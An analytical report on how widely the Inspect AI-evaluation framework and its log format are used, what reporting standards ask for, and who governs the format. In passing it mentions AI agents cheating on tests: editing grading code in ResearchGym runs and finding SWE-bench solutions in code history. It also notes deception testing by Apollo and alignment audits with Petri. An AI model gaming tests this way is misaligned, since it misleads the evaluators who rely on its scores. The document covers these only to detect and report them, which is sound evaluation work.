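CAISI has good reason to withhold some logs. PortBench, its test of rewriting programs in another language, is private, and so are the questions CAISI used from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Publishing those transcripts would spoil the tests. The reason is weaker for public benchmarks, and CAISI could publish the temperature or the number of attempts without revealing any questions.

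### Other governments

The UK AI Security Institute writes that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect, without naming them. The best evidence about particular countries comes from an international network of government testers, which has run several joint exercises.

Slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, list Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect as the tools for these exercises. The first exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. One lesson was that the participants needed to make their methods consistent. The second tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and included Cybench's hacking challenges. The slides are first-hand evidence that the network used Inspect, but they don't show which members ran it or whether Korea uses it for its own work.

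The third exercise, in July 2025, is the most relevant because it tested agents. According to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

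The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise and Australia contributed, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It is plausible that the AI Office used Inspect, since the British institute uses it for its own hacking tests. But a member can take part in a joint test without adopting a partner's software, and Singapore also promotes a tool of its own.

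Canada is also connected to Inspect through the Vector Institute, a research organisation in Toronto that helped to build Inspect Evals. But the institute's work is little evidence of what the Canadian government's testers use.

### Independent evaluators

**Apollo Research**, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had run tens of thousands of samples in a framework it had built itself. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to abandon that framework and build all new evaluations in Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also describes the disadvantages. Apollo expected to lose some control over design and wait longer for new features, and it thought moving its existing tests could take weeks. It also disliked Inspect's looser checking of data types, which can let programming errors through.

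The UK AI Security Institute's account of Apollo's decision is slightly too flattering. The institute writes that Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and interpretability tools, but in its post Apollo said it *expected* Inspect to add these features. The prediction was at least partly right, because UK AISI released a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025. Apollo was relying on the development team, whose quick replies had impressed it, as much as on the software that existed at the time.

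Apollo also hoped that others would converge on Inspect as the "default sharing standard". It was referring to sharing tests, because rewriting its evaluations for partners who used other frameworks had been painful. Organisations could share tests in this way without sharing their logs.

**METR** studies how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It built a framework called Vivaria in 2023, and in January 2026 it announced that it had moved its evaluations to Inspect (METR, 2026). METR's *Vivaria* recommends that new projects use Inspect too.

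In the same update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This took the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. If a model's result shifted between the two editions, the cause could be the task changes, the new framework or both. Researchers who switch frameworks can separate the two effects by running the old tasks in the new framework.

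METR's own documents are good evidence that it keeps logs. One of them, *Inspect Hawk*, describes Hawk, the platform METR built around Inspect. Inspect writes each log to Amazon S3, and Hawk then copies the results into a database that staff can search. Permissions for each group of models control who may read the logs. Staff can correct scores or invalidate samples in batches, and Hawk records these edits in an audit trail. The trail adds some of the protection that Inspect lacks, but METR controls it, so outsiders would have to trust METR.

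METR doesn't publish everything it keeps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its analysis code and raw data, which let a reader check the statistics. But the raw data could be a table of tasks and scores, so its release doesn't show that METR publishes transcripts.

**Epoch AI**, a research group that tracks AI progress, has gone furthest in publishing its logs. It runs its own benchmarks in Inspect and provides a log viewer for each run, where anyone can read the model's answers and see how the scorer graded them. Epoch AI introduced the system as a "comprehensive record" of the prompt, response and score for each question.

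These logs can help readers understand surprising results. Random guessing should score 25 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, but Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 15 per cent over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such scores to formatting, because the scorer gives no points unless the answer has the form "Answer: B". A reader who suspects that the model chose more correct answers than its score suggests can check the logs of those runs.

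Epoch AI has also lacked the records it needed to explain why its results differed from a developer's. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55 per cent, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but can't identify them, because people who report such scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

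Its own publication has limits:

- The viewer doesn't cover MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because of discussions about copyright.
- For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, readers can see the model's work on only ten public questions.
- Visitors have to solve a CAPTCHA, which keeps out the crawlers that collect training data. It also keeps out a researcher's script that tries to download many logs at once.
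- The published task code is "extremely close" to what Epoch AI ran, but it has not yet tied each run to an exact git revision.
- Epoch AI uses each provider's default temperature, so the logs don't record its value.
- The site also shows results from other organisations' leaderboards. Epoch AI didn't run those tests and has less insight into how others did.

The first three restrictions protect questions or the rights of their owners. Leaving out the revision and temperatures has no such benefit, and Epoch AI could easily fix both omissions. It already plans to pin the revision.

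### AI companies

The clearest named use of Inspect by a major AI company is in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports about a dozen safety and capability tests but names Inspect for only one of them. That test is Cybench, on which Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of the challenges.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 53 per cent for the newer model next to Grok 4's 43 per cent, but doesn't name the harness. Cybench has 40 challenges, so if each model attempted every one once, the scores correspond to 21 and 17 successes. Four extra successes are well within the range of chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points. A change of harness could also have produced them. xAI may have used Inspect again, and the table would look the same either way.

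By August 2026, xAI was more often naming the harnesses it used, and most of them weren't Inspect. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), many tests ran in Grok Build, xAI's own coding agent. Others ran in harnesses from Cursor, Mercor, Databricks, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, or in the open-source agents Terminus-2 and mini-swe-agent. On some tests, each competitor's model ran in its own maker's harness, so the scores compare whole products instead of models alone. Outside firms ran many of these evaluations. A company that relies on outside evaluators can't make its results uniform by adopting Inspect, because those evaluators have their own software.

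Anthropic uses Inspect less directly, through Petri, its tool for automated alignment tests. Petri has one model play out a scenario with the model under test and another judge the transcript. When Petri came out, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had built it on Inspect, and Anthropic had already used it on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that Anthropic has run Inspect regularly for alignment tests, but it doesn't show how Anthropic measures coding or scientific knowledge.

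Petri also brings Inspect to people who didn't choose it. xAI built the internal tool for its Grok 4.20 alignment audit from Petri 2.0, so the audit may well have run on Inspect code, although xAI doesn't mention this. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now describes Petri as a joint project with a team at the UK institute. Anthropic gave Petri away so that it would be independent of any AI company and its results would seem neutral. For the same reason, companies that would hesitate to use a competitor's framework might accept Inspect.

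This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta use Inspect for their own evaluations. Anthropic has used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI itself uses Inspect. A system card that doesn't mention Inspect would also be weak evidence that a company doesn't use it, since xAI, for example, is inconsistent about naming its harnesses.

### Researchers and the usage figures

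Inspect had more than 240 contributors as of June 2026, which shows that many people care enough to improve it and that the project doesn't depend on a handful of government engineers. The count is a poor estimate of the number of users, because it includes anyone who corrected a single line and leaves out laboratories that run Inspect every day without changing it.

The collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but that count doesn't show which ones people run. It also depends on what qualifies. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), a study of whether evidence from the collection supports the conclusions people draw from it, found 124 eligible evaluations in one saved version of the Inspect Evals repository. The study also notes that since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. Some tests on UK AISI's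 list come from another framework. For example, CRUST-Bench, in which models translate programs from C to Rust, runs in Inspect through an adapter for Harbor, which packages agent tests in containers. The total can therefore rise without anyone writing a new test for Inspect.

Download counts would be even harder to interpret. METR's Hawk creates a new software environment for every evaluation, so unless it stores a copy of the package, one organisation could download Inspect thousands of times. A university that installs it once on a shared server would count as one download.

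Catalogues can also understate how much a tool is used. The OECD's entry for Inspect lists no use cases, although several organisations clearly depend on the framework. The catalogue relies on users to submit their experience, and apparently none has.

Individual papers show what researchers use Inspect for. *BenchMarker* uses it partly "to motivate further use" and names another adopter, AstaBench, a set of tests for scientific research agents. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to decide how much human oversight a company's agent needs. Its software runs on Inspect, which provides the evidence, but a separate layer handles the deployment decision. In principle, that layer could take its evidence from another harness.

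*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) tests agents that can read files, write files and run code. It describes Inspect as "not yet a universal standard in the field". The researchers used Inspect alongside another popular package, LangChain, which they used to call the models. Inspect records only the calls that pass through it, so some of the conversation could be missing from the log unless the researchers connected the two programs. A paper's use of Inspect therefore doesn't guarantee that its logs are complete.

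At least one research team, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), has released all of its code and agent trajectories. In *ResearchGym*, they asked agents to improve on the methods of five published AI papers. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the starting methods in only one of 15 runs. The researchers also built an agent in Inspect to check the records for cheating, such as edits to the grading code, and tested it on planted examples. They keep Inspect's `.eval` files, but some runs used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep their own records, so the release may contain several formats.

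### Requests for other people's logs

Few organisations ask outsiders for Inspect logs, but the maintainers of Inspect Evals do when somebody reports a fault, according to the collection's package page, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. The request makes sense because a description such as "the score is too low" gives them little to work with. It applies to people who want help and doesn't oblige anyone to publish a log with a score.

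The table shows the strongest claim the evidence supports for each adopter. Asking for logs is separate from the other three claims, because an organisation can request other people's logs and keep its own private.

| Organisation | Strongest supported claim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Publishes logs | Two mathematics tests wholly or mostly withheld |
| ResearchGym's authors | Publish transcripts | Not all are necessarily Inspect logs |
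| Inspect Evals maintainers | Ask others for logs | Only from people who report faults |
| UK AI Security Institute | Keeps logs | Many of its tests are private |
| CAISI | Keeps logs | Its reports give only some of the settings |
| METR | Keeps logs | Contents of its public raw data unclear |
| Apollo Research | Runs Inspect | Its post concerns sharing tests, not logs |
| Anthropic | Runs Inspect through Petri | Evidence mainly from press reports, for alignment tests only |
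| xAI | Has run Inspect | Named for one test, in 2025 |
| EU AI Office and the institutes of Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore | Took part in a network that used Inspect | No direct evidence that each ran it |

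## Comparing the log with what reporting standards ask for

The PDF is an example of how a file format becomes a de facto standard. Adobe introduced it in 1993 as its own document format and soon gave away the program for reading it. Once most computers could open a PDF, people who used other formats risked sending files the recipient couldn't read, so they switched too. Other companies then had a reason to write PDF software, which made the format more useful. The International Organization for Standardization made it a formal standard only in 2008.

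Something similar could happen with Inspect logs. If reviewers get used to opening a log and reading the transcripts, a laboratory that publishes only a table will face awkward questions, and one that uses another format will have to explain how to read it. Five tests help to show how far this has gone:

1. **Wide use.** Many organisations that don't answer to each other produce the format.
2. **Readers who expect it.** People who receive a result ask for the log and object when it is missing.
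3. **Independent tools.** Programs by outside developers can read the files.
4. **A stable, openly governed specification.** A written description exists, old files stay readable and outsiders have a say in changes.
5. **Reference by official bodies.** Governments or standards organisations name the format in their guidance.

Readers' expectations matter most, because a format used only in private puts no pressure on anyone else. Open governance affects how long a standard lasts more than whether it exists, since people treated the PDF as a standard for years while Adobe alone controlled it. An official reference can speed up adoption even if it isn't binding.

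### Official guidance

The main American guidance, AI 800-2, is still a draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, released it on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing objectives and benchmarks to running the tests and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST's news list showed no final version in early December.

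According to Princeton University's comments on the draft, Practice 1.1 is to define clear objectives and Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that meet them. The Princeton researchers consider accuracy insufficient and want NIST to treat reliability as an objective too. An Inspect log can supply the data to measure reliability, since it keeps all four attempts at each question in the security test, but it can't establish how reliable the model needs to be.

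CAISI deals with logs more directly in its advice on cheating. It recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or else information about their configurations and review processes. Its example is SWE-bench, whose maintainers host logs of the attempts on its leaderboard. After people discovered that agents could find solutions in the code's history, they could use those logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the results. The advice would apply equally to transcripts in any readable format.

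CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties still include helping industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its newest draft on testing, announced on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, or how much a system improves people's ability to do something. An Inspect log could record the model's side of such a study, but probably not what the participants did with its answers.

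The clearest official support for logs comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government testers from nine countries and the EU. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, as well as the logs of any model that acts as a judge. They should also record the model version, provider, code commit and settings. Metadata should show whether each log comes from a debugging run, a development run or the final test.

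The guidance names Inspect four times, always together with Singapore's Moonshot, as software that can help with this work. An evaluator who kept equally full records in another program would also be following the advice. The guidance recommends retaining logs, so an organisation could follow it fully without showing them to anyone. Agent tests, for which logs are most useful, are formally outside the document's scope, although NAAIMES thinks many of the practices apply to them. NAAIMES members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

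The reference to Inspect is not fully independent, because the UK, whose institute created the software, is coordinating the network in 2026. But other governments have also endorsed the text. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, presents the guidance on the department's website and notes that Australia's AI Safety Institute contributed to it.

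The network's earlier statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), records a consensus that reports should let others replicate a result, that templates help with this, and that evaluators should check their results, for example by analysing transcripts. The members could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. ISED expects more evaluators to use templates and points to one from CAISI, but it warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Neither the February statement nor the Canadian advice mentions Inspect.

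These texts agree partly because the same organisations shaped them. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the February consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts. The July guidance builds on AI 800-2, and ISED refers readers to both. The texts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent judgements would be.

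The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal force than the other texts, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires tests to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test.

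The safety chapter, published in July 2025, also has companies give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. It doesn't prescribe a format. A company with Inspect logs could pick five transcripts in minutes, but the right to request more is important because a sample of five can easily miss a fault. If a fault affects one attempt in ten, the chance that none of the five shows it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

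### Proposals from researchers

Researchers have also proposed reporting standards, and some of these call for information that no harness could collect, so a person has to write it. STREAM, a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological risks, covers the threat that a test is relevant to, the effort made to bring out the model's abilities, and how well people do on the same test. Eval Factsheets is a questionnaire about the design of a test, including who made it, what it measures and how reliable it is.

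*Evaluation Cards* draws on a wider range of advice, with 730 recommendations taken from 52 papers after a screening of 748. It sorts the recommendations into five categories: design, preparation, execution, the later life of the test, and reporting. Logging a run is only one part of execution.

The paper also compares existing schemes, and classifies Inspect as a format for run data, with no credit as a reporting framework. STREAM and Eval Factsheets get partial credit as frameworks and none for run data, while HELM gets partial credit for both. This seems fair to Inspect, whose log has detailed fields for what happened during a run but none for explaining why the test is worth running.

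Still, many published results lack run data. *Evaluation Cards* finds that where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties filled in 16.6 per cent of the minimum fields for reproducing it and the developers filled in none. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of the groups compared.

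An Inspect log would supply most of the missing details. On the Evaluation Cards site, the EvalEval Coalition asks contributors for the temperature, the maximum answer length and the harness, and, for agent tests, the plan and limits. The header of an Inspect log has fields for all of these, though some may be empty if the tester relies on default settings.

The researchers also give a practical reason to prefer automatic records. Forms and checklists filled in by hand duplicate work that evaluators have already done for model reports, and few people have adopted them. The researchers therefore built their cards mainly from published information. This makes the cards easier to produce, but they omit decisions that rarely appear in published results, such as commitments made before a run and changes made after a pilot. Documentation that depends on automatic collection will tend to omit such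 decisions too.

### What the log covers

The table compares the main reporting requirements with the contents of an Inspect log. It names some sources of each requirement, but there may be others.

| Demand | Who makes it | How an Inspect log meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | NAAIMES, ISED | Automatically, apart from details the provider doesn't disclose |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and similar settings | NAAIMES, *Evaluation Cards* | Automatically, if the tester sets them |
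| Prompts, answers and agents' actions | NAAIMES | Automatically |
| The grader, its instructions and its decisions | NAAIMES, ISED | Automatically |
| Number of attempts and how they were combined | NAAIMES | Automatically |
| Code commit | NAAIMES | Automatically, if the task is in a git repository |
| Uncertainty | NAAIMES, ISED | Automatically, if the task includes a standard error |
| Whether a run was a trial or the final test | NAAIMES | Only with tags or metadata |
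| Whether the model's safeguards were on | NAAIMES | Only with metadata |
| The tester's relationship with the developer | ISED | Only with metadata |
| Purpose of the test and what it measures | NAAIMES, ISED, NIST's AI 800-2 | Written report |
| Threat model | STREAM | Written report |
| Elicitation effort: what the testers tried, and why they chose the final settings | NAAIMES, STREAM | Written report, with earlier logs as evidence |
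| Checks of the grader against human judgement | NAAIMES, ISED | Written report |
| Validity | EU code, NAAIMES, ISED | Written report |
| Interpretation and limitations | ISED | Written report |

A tester can deal with the metadata rows in one command. For the security test, it would need these additions:

```bash
inspect eval security_advice.py \
    --metadata run_stage=final \
    --metadata safeguards=provider-default \
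    --metadata evaluator_relationship=third_party
```

The last name matches the field in Every Eval Ever, which may make later conversion easier.

Even the automatic rows can need some explanation. The log gives a standard error of 0.064 for the security test, calculated by treating the 50 questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. If those 50 were the only questions that mattered, the uncertainty would come just from how the model's answers vary between attempts. According to NIST's summary, another of its publications, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Readers can't tell from the standard error why the statistical model behind it was the right one.

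**Elicitation** is the clearest example of why a log needs an accompanying report. It means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs at the level the test is meant to measure. Suppose the tester tries twelve versions of `expert.txt` on all 50 questions and publishes only the log of the best one. The log would be complete, but the score would probably be too high, because some of that version's advantage would be luck on those particular questions.

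NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three sets to prevent this. Testers explore with two to five questions, adjust the settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. In the security test, the split could be 3, 35 and 12 questions. If scores vary between questions as much as before, the standard error on 12 questions would be 0.452 / √12, or about 0.13, twice as large as on all 50. This would avoid the bias but make the result very imprecise. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a small test like this one needs either more questions or less tuning.

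Inspect would record which questions each run used, so a reader with all the logs could check that the three sets didn't overlap. A reader with only the final log would see 12 questions but couldn't tell that there had been 12 prompts. The written report has to include the number of prompt versions, the reasons for rejecting them and how the tester divided the questions.

Validity depends even less on the log. The security test might measure whether a model can name the right algorithm without showing that people who follow its advice build secure systems. Transcripts can show that an answer was right for the wrong reason, but the tester has to justify any conclusion about real-world use drawn from the score.

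### Who controls the format

The log format is part of Inspect's code. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, but the maintainers decide what to accept. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to log files describes the fields and the commands for reading them, but it doesn't describe a procedure for changing the format or a way for other users to vote on changes.

Every Eval Ever has more formal rules than Inspect. Batzner and colleagues distinguish core maintainers, contributors and community reviewers, and significant schema changes go through public proposal and review. Core maintainers still have the final word in a dispute, so the practical difference from Inspect may be small when people disagree. Outsiders still benefit from knowing when a change is coming and how to object to it.

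Each Inspect log has a field for the version of the file format, which is currently 2. It was already 2 in 2024, before an April 2026 change made Inspect store each message only once. That change required Inspect Scout 0.4.22 or later, even though Meridian Labs also develops Scout. An outside program that supports version 2 could therefore fail to read part of a new log.

The recorded version of Inspect does not reliably indicate a log's layout, because it identifies the software that ran the test, and a tester can later convert an old log to the new storage method. A log from a 2025 run could therefore have a 2025 version of Inspect in its header and a 2026 layout. Developers of other tools have to look at a file's contents to know how to read it, or let Inspect read it.

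Recent versions of Inspect can read and convert old logs, so the change didn't make archives useless. It caused problems for people using older analysis tools with new logs. For documentation that has to last, it is more important that old logs stay readable than that old tools can read new ones.

The maintainers are also free to change the log format again, since the package is still labeled "beta" and its version numbers still begin with 0.3. By a common software convention, versions below 1.0 are not guaranteed to be compatible with later releases. The label indicates little about quality, since several government institutes rely on Inspect.

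Organisations that archive logs can protect themselves cheaply by storing the schema with a plain-text copy of each log:

```bash
inspect log schema > logs/schema.json
inspect log dump logs/security_advice.eval > logs/security_advice.json
```

The schema file explains the structure of the log file. Someone who finds both in ten years should be able to understand them without installing a 2026 version of Inspect. But the schema describes only one version of the format, so a developer who wants to know what has changed must compare it with an earlier schema.

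### Other harnesses and Hugging Face

Inspect's main rivals also save their results, and each does something that Inspect doesn't.

| Harness | What it saves | Main difference from an Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Separate files for the settings, the requests and answers, and the scores | Other programs can load one part easily, but files can go missing |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Overall results, and individual answers if the tester asks for them | Hashes of each question, prompt and target reveal changes to the test |
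| Harbor | A folder for each attempt, with the agent's actions and the test results | A separate format for agent records, which other programs can adopt |

HELM and lm-evaluation-harness were developed around tests in which a model answers a question once, and neither was designed for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. Their records suit single-answer tests well, and the hashes in lm-evaluation-harness would have exposed the mismatched Entity-Matching questions that Batzner and colleagues found in HELM.

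Harbor is a closer competitor for agent tests. It comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench and runs agents in containers, including commercial products such as Claude Code that keep their own records. To make these records comparable, the team wrote the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, which specifies how to record an agent's messages, tool calls and results. The format is versioned separately from Harbor, and developers can adopt it without using Harbor. It is harder to adopt Inspect's log format without using Inspect, because much of the log describes Inspect's tasks, solvers and scorers.

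The competition is not all or nothing. When a tester runs one of Harbor's tests through Inspect's adapter, the result is an Inspect log.

Hugging Face has adopted Inspect's way of defining tests much more than its way of recording them. Its community evaluations, which started in February 2026, let the owner of a dataset register it as a benchmark by adding a file called `eval.yaml`, which defines the test in a form based on Inspect's tasks so that other people can run it too. The results go into a short file on the model's page, with the score and, optionally, a link to the source. A model's developer can therefore take part without publishing a log or running Inspect.

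### One format or several

With a single format, reviewers would need to learn only one set of fields, and a scanner that finds refusals in one laboratory's transcripts would work on every laboratory's. Converters are an imperfect substitute, because conversion can drop the grader's name or mark an unscored answer as wrong. If the British and American institutes publish different scores for the same model on ExploitBench, a reader with two logs in the same format could find the differences in settings within minutes.

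Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless warn against "premature convergence on inferior approaches". Docent, Inspect Scout and Apollo Research's Revealer all appeared in 2025, so people have had little time to find out which approach is best. The warning deserves some weight because Allaire and two other authors from the UK AI Security Institute would gain more than most if everyone settled on Inspect's format.

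Inspect's history gives a reason not to standardize the log format yet. If a standards body had fixed the format in 2025, the maintainers could not have stopped storing repeated messages in April 2026 without getting its approval or breaking the standard. Agents are still changing, and runs with thousands of cooperating agents may expose other weaknesses in the format.

Waiting also does harm, because every year without a common format adds results that nobody can compare. Even a poor shared format could be better than several good ones. But a shared format would not fill the most damaging gaps in published results if everybody kept their logs private. SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have all begun to release logs with their scores, as Kirgis and colleagues note, without waiting for agreement on a format.

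It therefore makes more sense to agree first on what a log must contain. The list could start with the automatic rows in the table above and add details that converters tend to lose, such as which samples went unscored and why. Governments would probably find such a list easier to endorse than a particular country's software. NAAIMES has already listed the contents of a good log and named two programs that can produce one. A single format is still worth requiring within a joint exercise, where participants can choose it together, fix the version of Inspect for a few months and change it before the next round.
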